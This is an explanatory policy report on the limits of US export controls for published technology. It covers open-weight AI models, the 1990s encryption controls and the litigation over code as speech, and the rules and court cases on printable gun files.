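# Open-source AI and robotics and the limits of export controls

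## How export controls work and where publication escapes them

Export controls require a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or people. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), such as machine tools, sensors, computer chips and encryption software. According to Cremean (2026), AI poses a difficulty for these controls because technology created in the United States can strengthen competitors' armed forces and economies as well as the country's own.

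Export licensing suits physical goods. A machine tool has a seller, a buyer and a customs declaration, and an official can stop it at a port. But much advanced technology now also exists as files that anyone can download, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learns in training), the control software of a drone or the drawings of a robot. Whether a government can keep a technology from others once its files are public depends partly on the law, and US law deliberately exempts most published material from export controls. It also depends on how much of the capability is in the file.

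### When an export needs a licence

The main US rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter has to settle several questions in order.

An exporter first determines whether the EAR apply. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some goods made abroad. A foreign product with controlled American components generally comes under the EAR if those components exceed 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. The EAR impose no obligations for items outside this scope, which is why it matters so much that published files fall outside it.

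The next step is to classify the item against BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read these numbers. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories. The A stands for equipment and components; a D would mean software and an E technology, which in the EAR means technical know-how. The last three digits indicate the reason for control, here national security. Items under the EAR that match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most can go to most places without a licence.

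Whether a listed item needs a licence then depends on its destination. The Country Chart sets countries against reasons for control, and an X in a cell means that the exporter needs a licence. In an example from BIS, an exporter is sending Chad a $10,000 item controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column and none under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. One exception in the sample entry covers only shipments worth up to $5,000, so it does not apply here. Another might, but the exporter must check its conditions.

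Finally, even an ordinary item can need a licence because of who is buying it or how they intend to use it. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations and people who may not receive specified items without a licence. BIS's *Entity List* dates it to February 1997, when it was meant to identify those who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. If an entry covers "all items subject to the EAR", even an EAR99 item needs a licence for that buyer. According to BIS, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides who goes on the list.

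Restricting companies by name can miss the unlisted companies they own. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027.

BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable for export license applications. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS approves it, returns it, announces that it intends to deny it, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The overall limit is 90 days, not counting time spent on certain checks and on questions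 to the applicant. If BIS intends to deny an application, it tells the applicant the legal basis and allows 20 days to respond.

BIS denied only 2% of 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023 and took 38 days on average, Marine Link reported. In calendar year 2025 it handled about 30,500 and took 62 days. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of US technology exporters, found far longer waits than the official average, though its sample leans towards semiconductor exports. The 2% figure probably understates what licensing stops, since companies may not propose sales they expect BIS to refuse. Approvals also give the government a record of who received what.

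### Exports that involve no shipment

Several rules extend the meaning of "export" beyond shipping goods across a border. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as sharing controlled know-how or source code with a foreign person in the United States. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a Californian laboratory, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens do not count as foreign persons. The rule also does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

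The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad, even those with no American parts. The item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Its destination or buyer must also be one the rule covers. For example, a factory in Asia that makes chips on machines built with controlled American technology may need a US licence to sell them to a company on the Entity List, even if neither the chips nor the two companies have ever been in the United States. The rule works only where foreign manufacturers cannot easily do without the American tools. It depends on a chokepoint, which is a step in making or using a technology that few suppliers control and a government can therefore restrict.

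BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing anything, by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that a given export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains these letters using one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received on 12 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before the company exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Whether using a model over the internet is an export remains disputed, but the episode shows how fast such a letter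 works when one company holds the technology. If the weights had already been on thousands of private computers, no recipient of a letter could have withdrawn them.

Weapons come under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR cover the arms, related technical data and services on the US Munitions List, and anything that falls exclusively under them is outside the EAR. A drone maker therefore has to work out first which department's rules apply to it.

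Much of what both departments control comes from lists agreed by groups of governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of about forty states that maintain common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members, which do not include China, each decide which licences to grant. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, does the same for missiles and drones. Its members most tightly restrict those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Neither group is based on a treaty, so the controls take effect only through each member's national law.

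### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes most published material from these controls. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and posting on a public website. It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to a journal's editors or reviewers, if the sender intends it to become public on acceptance. The current wording dates from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule meant partly to make compliance easier.

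That wording limits the exclusion to information. The published plan of a motor can be exported freely, but the motor itself is an ordinary item under the EAR and may need a licence.

The section doesn't require the publisher to ask BIS first, so posting a file is also enough to change its legal status.

Third, and more oddly, the controls apply to developers who keep a technology proprietary but not to those who release it to everyone. A neighbouring provision exempts the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but those results come under the EAR if a company decides to keep them proprietary. AI policy has made the same distinction. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an ECCN for the weights of the most advanced closed models and excluded open ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*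 (2026) reports that BIS removed even that entry in November 2026.

Despite the exclusion, some published encryption software stays under the EAR, as do published files that are ready to run on a machine to make a gun. Americans who publish are also still bound by the separate rules against assisting foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes.

This gap exists for constitutional and scientific reasons. The Harvard Law Review essay ties section 734.7 to the free access to information that the First Amendment protects, and points to a parallel exemption for "informational materials" in US sanctions law. Researchers also routinely share results across borders, and requiring a licence for every paper would stop them.

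Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds a practical reason in the case of AI. To restrict an open model by nationality, its developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads it, and the model would then no longer be open. People who were shut out could still get a copy through an intermediary or by theft.

That last argument is persuasive for a file already in circulation but weaker for one still on its developer's servers, since a government that could lawfully forbid the first release would have no downloaders to check. The legal exclusion is a policy choice that BIS has already narrowed for encryption and guns and could narrow again as far as the courts allow, but no rule change would make it possible to recall copies already released. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam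 (2026) accepts that developers lose control once weights are out, but argues that export controls can still work only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

### What a download contains and what it lacks

The location of those chokepoints depends on what the recipient of a file still has to obtain, which differs greatly between open weights, open-source software and open hardware designs.

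An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. BIS's 2025 framework explains why the weights are the part worth guarding. A model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Its architecture, the arrangement of those operations, is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Training is expensive because large clusters of advanced chips must process huge quantities of data and adjust the weights until the outputs become useful. Whoever downloads the weights avoids that expense. They can run the model on their own machines without an account or monitoring, train it further on data of their choice, and try to remove its refusals. They cannot repeat the original training unless the developer also releases the data and code. They still need people who know how to run the model and chips to run it on, from a single laptop for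 a small model to a rack of specialised processors for the largest. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a chip shortage limits how many copies someone can run, and how fast, more than whether they can run it at all.

Open-source software comes as source code, with a licence that lets anyone read, alter and redistribute it. Someone who receives an open-source drone autopilot, the program that reads the sensors and sets the speed of each motor, can adapt it to a different aircraft or delete a limit on where it flies. The computer it runs on is cheap, but the recipient must also buy or build an airframe, motors, batteries, a radio and a satellite-navigation receiver, and someone has to tune the controls so that the drone stays in the air.

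Open hardware files include drawings, circuit layouts, parts lists and assembly instructions. They save the recipient much of the design work but little of the manufacturing. Unlike a copy of a program, each new robot needs its own motors, gearboxes, sensors and battery, and someone skilled enough to machine, solder and calibrate them. In principle, export controls keep most of their force here because the parts are physical objects. How well they work in practice depends on how many companies sell each part, and in how many countries.

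### Prevention, delay, cost and knowledge

Judging whether a control worked is harder than it sounds, and the US government has a poor record of trying. In 2007 its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office, criticised the lack of any systematic way to evaluate export controls, as Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* recounts. Much of the public argument treats containment, keeping a capability from chosen actors, as something that either holds or fails. It is more useful to look for four separate effects:

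- Prevention: the actor does not get the capability at all.
- Delay: the actor gets it later than it otherwise would have.
- Added cost: the actor pays more for it, or settles for a worse version.
- Knowledge of who has it: the government can tell which actors hold the capability, and roughly how much of it.

A control can do well on one of these and badly on another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that US controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, but notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, still released highly competitive open-weight models. The controls added to the cost of developing such models without preventing it. A Just Security essay accepts that controls may buy time but argues that they cannot settle who leads in AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that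 broad restrictions may push activity into other jurisdictions and leave the government knowing less about where models go.

The answer also depends on the actor. According to Just Security's essay on open-source models, a state with access to powerful closed models gains little from one more open release, while smaller groups may depend on open models. An obstacle that a state would hardly notice might be enough to stop such a group.

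An export control that only delays access to a capability can still be worth its cost, though people dismiss delay more readily than its other effects because the capability gets through in the end. Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 water plants use a controller with a security flaw, that a new AI tool can exploit the flaw, and that engineers repair 40 plants a month. Without a control, a hostile group obtains the tool after 3 months, when 480 plants are still vulnerable. With one, it obtains the tool after 12 months, when 120 are. If the group then attacks a tenth of the vulnerable plants and does $2 million of damage at each, the control reduces the loss from $96 million to $24 million. It is therefore worth having if it costs less than $72 million, even though the group still gets the tool. All of that gain comes from the repairs made in the extra nine months. Without them, the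 group would still find 480 vulnerable plants, and the control would only postpone the damage.

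## Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, its main users were governments and armed forces. When programmers began giving it away as software, the US government tried to control its export as a weapon. The State Department's munitions list, which Judge Richey (1996) quotes in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, included cryptographic software alongside tanks and body armour, and exporters needed a licence for it.

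The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that good encryption would prevent it from reading them. Publishing encryption software did not remove the need for an export licence, because the department held that its exemption for public-domain information covered technical data and not encryption software.

### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Others posted it online, and copies soon turned up abroad. Programmers in several countries helped write the second version and released it in 1992 from Amsterdam and Auckland, so nobody had to export it from the United States.

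Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) cites a declaration about him as the target of a criminal investigation "for publishing encryption software on the internet". The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. By then PGP was already on computers abroad, and no action against Zimmermann could have removed it.

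PGP's supporters found a legal way to export it. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and the government did not stop books at the border. For version 5.0, in 1997, the company that then owned PGP printed about 6,000 pages of code. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled a working program. The job took about 70 people more than 1,000 hours, but it had to be done only once to supply everyone outside the United States.

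Fletcher notes that the 1996 export rules did not cover printed source code but did cover the same text on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. Officials knew about this gap, and the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

### The 40-bit limit

Companies could not distribute encryption as freely as Zimmermann's volunteers did. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was on the munitions list before 1996. Many companies therefore sold a strong version of their products at home and a weak one abroad.

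A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38). The 128-bit key is only about three times as long, but trying all its values takes 2^88 (roughly 300 trillion trillion) times as much work. The table gives the time to try every key at two speeds. On average, a search finds the right key in half that time.

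| Key length | Possible keys | At a million keys a second | At a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^19 years |

In the summer of 1995, Hal Finney, a programmer, published a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used the idle time of about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search for the 40-bit key. They tested some 850,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days, after covering just over half the possibilities. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

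Each key search decrypted only one session, because the browser picked a new key for the next. The encryption therefore still protected a shopper whose card number was worth less than a week of computing, but it was little use to a bank or a dissident. An intelligence agency with purpose-built machines could presumably find keys much faster than a graduate student could.

### Control moves to Commerce, then loosens

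In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) added the change to the EAR. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to add key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain. In July 1998, before the two years were up, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed that a machine costing under $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in less than three days.

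Key recovery also hurt sales. A presidential advisory subcommittee reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all US encryption had a back door for the US government.

The government gave up most of the controls on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption with keys of any length to non-government users after a technical review, except in embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. They could also export "retail" products to foreign governments. Open-source code needed no review, but the author had to email the bureau the web address or send it a copy by the time of posting. Under the rule, posting code where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination.

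### Three lawsuits over source code

By then three men had sued, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to license it.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department said the book needed no licence. He then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classed it as a defence article. Karn argued that the distinction was arbitrary and that the programs were already available abroad.

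Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code, but reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because of what it could do on a computer, not because of any idea it expressed. He therefore applied the more lenient test the Supreme Court had used for a ban on burning draft cards, which asks whether a rule serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. He considered whether the control was futile to be a foreign-policy judgement for the President. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort. In 1997, after control had moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without settling the speech question.

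Daniel Bernstein's case began as *Bernstein v. Department of State*. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four pages. It was partly a joke at the regulators' expense. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fixed-length output that is hard to reverse, and Snuffle turned any such function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code and, at first, his academic paper as well.

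A district judge held in 1996 that Snuffle's source code was protected speech, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as economists use graphs, and that it remains protected even though it can also run a machine. The majority found the licensing scheme's procedure unconstitutional because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought national security or foreign policy required it, applications that reached the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher called the holding narrow and did not extend it to compiled code.

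Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was closer to a tool than to speech, because most people who download it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the program. He believed Bernstein could still have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but could not have them struck down for everyone.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, Chief Judge Hug withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules first. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003), a government lawyer assured the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and the judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

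Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five he submitted needed a licence. It also said he could export a chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The court then sent the case back to be reconsidered under the rules of 2000.

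*Junger* is therefore the surviving appellate precedent, and it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. *Bernstein*, which people often cite to argue that code is speech, is not binding precedent, because the panel opinion was withdrawn and a district court's rulings do not bind other courts. None of the three cases left in force an appellate decision that export licensing of source code is unconstitutional. The law is even less settled for AI. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all.

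### What the controls achieved

US export controls did not prevent foreigners from getting strong encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, with keys longer than 56 bits. The researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

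Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count does not measure how many people used each product, and only about a fifth of the products are in the strong group. The survey is good evidence that a determined buyer could find strong encryption abroad in 1999, but much weaker evidence about what ordinary people had on their computers.

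The controls probably did slow the spread of encryption on ordinary computers. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, found that the controls "may have discouraged U.S. software producers from enhancing security features" of general-purpose programs. It also found that American software still dominated world markets, so a weak default in an American program reached a great many people. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by GILC, a coalition of civil-liberties groups that opposed the controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. Patents and weak demand also held encryption back, so it is hard to say how many years of delay the controls caused.

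The government's case rested mainly on that delay. An agency that intercepts communications worldwide benefits if most traffic is unencrypted or weakly encrypted, even if careful targets protect themselves, and many targets are careless. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) argued that the controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, which made those companies a chokepoint in the previous section's sense. The bureau conceded that proprietary encryption was easier to control than open source.

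The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, since the messages that the NSA read because of weak encryption are secret. Clinton's 1996 order declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about foreign availability could not be disclosed or reviewed in court without revealing classified information.

The harm from export controls is easier to see. The 1998 subcommittee described Brokat, a German company that entered the internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In four years, Brokat grew from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European market. It is only one case, but it shows a control on American software creating a foreign competitor that American licensing rules could not reach.

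Fifteen years after the liberalisation, researchers found that the old export rules still weakened web security. Web browsers and servers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection, and many servers still accepted export-grade methods. These used 512-bit public keys, which are much weaker than their length suggests because an attacker can factor them instead of guessing. In the FREAK attack, disclosed in March 2015, an attacker between the browser and server altered the opening request to ask for an export-grade key. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could factor it in hours with about $100 of rented computing, and since many servers reused the same key for long periods, factoring one key could expose many connections. At disclosure, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates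 were vulnerable.

The Logjam attack, published that May, was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, and it needed no bug in the browser. Most vulnerable servers used the same few 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of calculation on one of those primes, the researchers could break individual connections using it in about a minute each. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. The victims included Americans, although the export rules were never meant to weaken their encryption.

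The controls gave the government some years of weaker encryption in mass-market products, but the harm fell partly on its own citizens. They worked on companies that had sales to lose but failed almost immediately against PGP, which was free.

### The rule for published encryption code today

The 2000 rule still required authors to tell the government where they posted their code. In 2021 BIS dropped that requirement for most of them. According to Sidley (2021), BIS expected notifications about public encryption software to fall by 80%.

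Under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code is now outside the EAR, whatever its key length. The exception is "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. Anyone who posts such code must email its location or a copy to BIS and a second government address. According to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, compiled programs are also outside the EAR if their source code is public and the author has sent any required notice. A company that builds published code into its own product is not automatically exempt, because it has created a new item and must classify the whole product.

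## Printable gun files and the one exception for published designs

US regulators have freed almost all published encryption code from export controls, but since 2020 the EAR have covered some files for making guns even after someone has posted them for anyone to download. This is the closest precedent for controlling a physical object, such as a drone or robot, whose design is already public.

### From the Liberator to the 2020 rule

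Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, promotes access to guns by publishing files for making them. The files are for 3D printers, which build an object from raw material, and computer-controlled milling machines, which carve one from a block. In May 2013 the group posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol.

The State Department wrote to Defense Distributed on 8 May 2013 asking it to take its files down, according to Judge Davis in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). The department argued that posting technical data about weapons where foreigners could download it was an export under the ITAR and needed prior approval.

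Defense Distributed complied, but the files had already spread. The group told Forbes that people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days. Its lawyers claim "millions of downloads" for everything it posted in 2012–2013 and during a brief return in 2018 (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Both figures come from the publisher, which had reason to advertise its reach. But Davis noted that in 2016 third-party sites such as The Pirate Bay still offered every file the group had taken down.

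Defense Distributed asked the department to rule on the files. The ITAR provided for a preliminary answer within ten working days, but a decision took almost two years. Lawfare reports that the department found six of the original files to be controlled. The department restricted exports of the files for making gun parts with the milling machine that Defense Distributed sold, but not exports of the machine itself or its manual.

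In 2015 the group sued, arguing that the approval requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. A district judge refused to suspend the requirement while the case continued, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one. Davis, writing for the majority, compared the harm from two possible mistakes without deciding whether the files were speech. If the court let the group post new files and the government later won, copies would stay online for good, but if the court wrongly blocked the files, the group could still post them later. That reasoning is persuasive for unreleased files, but not for the Liberator, which had already been released. A dissent from the refusal to rehear the case, in *Defense Distributed v. United States*, objected that the group had been "effectively muzzled for over three years".

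The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, citing rule changes that the State and Commerce Departments were planning. The Court declined the case in January 2018, and that June the government settled. It agreed to let the group publish and to pay about $40,000 of its legal costs. The files went back online in late July, but only for a few days. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the State Department from allowing the release. The group then mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November, according to Judge Krause in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

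The planned changes took effect on 9 March 2020. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) moved most non-automatic firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Control List, because the State Department had concluded that they gave the United States no critical military or intelligence advantage. Exporters still needed authorisation to send these firearms to any country. The states went back to court, and an injunction kept the gun files under the State Department until May 2021. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) then directed questions about the files to Commerce, and BIS added twelve answers about the new rule to its website.

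### What section 734.7(c) covers

Paragraph (a) of section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the EAR, but paragraph (c) makes an exception for some gun files. A file stays under control only if it meets every condition in paragraph (c). The table breaks down BIS's published wording phrase by phrase.

| Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "software" or "technology" | A program, or technical know-how in any form |
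| "for the production of a firearm, or firearm frame or receiver" | A complete gun, or the part that US law treats as the gun, if it falls under certain entries of the Commerce Control List |
| "made available by posting on the internet" | Online publication, and not a printed book or a lecture |
| "in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code" | AMF files describe the shape of an object; G-code lists the movements of a machine |
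| "ready for insertion into" | Usable by a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment to make the frame, receiver or complete gun |

The paragraph singles out the frame or receiver because of how federal law regulates guns domestically. Davis explains that the lower receiver is the only part of an AR-15 that federal law counts as a firearm. It normally carries the serial number, and buying one may require a background check, while the other parts can usually be bought anonymously. A file for a receiver therefore lets someone make the one part whose sale leaves a record. A machine-ready file for a magazine does not meet the conditions, so under paragraph (a) the export controls no longer apply to it once it is published.

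The readiness test separates a file's function from the ideas it conveys. Someone working from a drawing has to understand it and decide how to make the part, but a machine can follow a ready file even if its owner understands none of the contents. BIS wrote in the 2020 rule that "communication of ideas regarding such software or technology is freely permitted". The distinction resembles the one Judge Richey accepted in the 1990s between Karn's book and his diskette, and it lets the government argue that it is restricting a tool rather than an opinion.

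The line between design files and machine-ready files is less clear in practice. Blackman and Flores argue that no gun file makes anything by itself, since a user still needs other software, equipment, materials and judgement. BIS cannot have meant only files that need no further processing, because it gives AMF as an example, and a printer normally needs another program to turn the shape in an AMF file into movements. But a design file that needs only a quick automatic conversion is nearly as useful to its readers as a machine-ready one. The test works best where turning a design into instructions takes skill, and software keeps reducing the number of such cases.

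### Two files for the same part

Suppose a designer in Ohio has two files for the same rifle receiver and wants to put both on a website open to everyone.

One file is G-code that a suitable machine can use as it stands. It meets every condition in paragraph (c), so publishing it does not exempt it from export controls. Because people abroad can download it, the designer needs a BIS licence before posting it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations*. This applies even if the file is free or already available on other sites. Giving the file to another American in Ohio is not an export. BIS says it does not regulate transfers of gun files between US persons inside the country, though state law may.

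The other file is a drawing of the receiver with its dimensions and a written description. This too is technology for producing a firearm, and the designer could need a licence to email it privately to a customer abroad. But a person has to interpret the drawing before a machine can make the part, so paragraph (a) takes it out of the EAR once the designer posts it for everyone without restrictions. Posting it this way doesn't require a licence.

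### What the export rule did

The export controls did not prevent foreigners from getting the Liberator files, and probably delayed them by a few days at most. They had more effect on Defense Distributed's later work, because the group kept new designs off its website for about five years while it waited for approval.

Meanwhile, other designers were publishing files, some of them outside the United States. In 2020 a designer living in Germany released files for a semi-automatic gun meant for places where people cannot easily buy one. Rebels in Myanmar later made it to fight the military government. An American licensing rule does not normally apply to a German who publishes his own work.

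Gun files are still easy to find. In February 2026 California sued Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, which it accuses of distributing the files through linked websites. State prosecutors had used code from Gatalog's site to build a "fully functioning Glock-style handgun", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over 'Ghost Gun' Blueprints* (2026).

The number of people who print guns is much harder to determine. US police sent the federal firearms bureau 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. But those totals combine printed guns with guns assembled from kits or unfinished metal parts, so the rise is weak evidence that more people are printing them. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits as firearms and so requires serial numbers and background checks for them. That rule could reduce the total without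 affecting printing.

### What domestic criminal law added

Governments can prosecute people who make guns, wherever the files came from. A Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison in 2014 for making guns with a 3D printer. The files stayed online, but the sentence gave people in Japan a reason not to use them.

New Jersey has gone further and made sharing the files a crime. A November 2018 law bars anyone without a manufacturer's licence from printing a firearm, receiver, magazine or component. It also forbids giving an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make one. According to Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, a 2022 amendment raised the offence from third to second degree, which normally carries five to ten years in prison.

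The state law covers much that section 734.7(c) does not. It applies even when both parties are American, covers magazines and other components, and expressly includes design files. But it protects only New Jersey. According to Krause, Defense Distributed has screened visitors to its website since 2020. It refuses files to people outside the United States, which fits the export rule, and to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence, which follows from the state law. These refusals do not affect copies on other people's sites.

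States have relied mainly on civil action against distributors. New Jersey began with a cease-and-desist letter to Defense Distributed in July 2018. In *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses Gatalog and CTRLPew of unlawfully supplying people not licensed to make firearms with code for guns, large magazines and devices that convert pistols to automatic fire.

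Officials are also targeting the printers and materials needed to make guns from these files. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printer makers to include technology that blocks gun designs. San Diego County has sued Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament that printers use, over its marketing ties to printed guns, as Edwards (2026) reports in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*. Printers and filament are physical goods with identifiable sellers, but they are poor chokepoints because many companies make them and nearly all their customers print things other than guns.

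### Whether gun files are speech

Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law under the First Amendment and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A court must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates, and the publisher must supply those facts.

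Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score in *Junger*. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, but code can make a machine do something without expressing anything. She also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but the robbery is still not protected speech.

The group lost because its complaint listed many file formats without identifying which were machine-ready or what each conveyed. The group turned down a chance to amend it. Krause expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects design files or machine-ready ones. The title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, by Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, therefore overstates the ruling. A publisher with a better complaint could still win under the same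 test.

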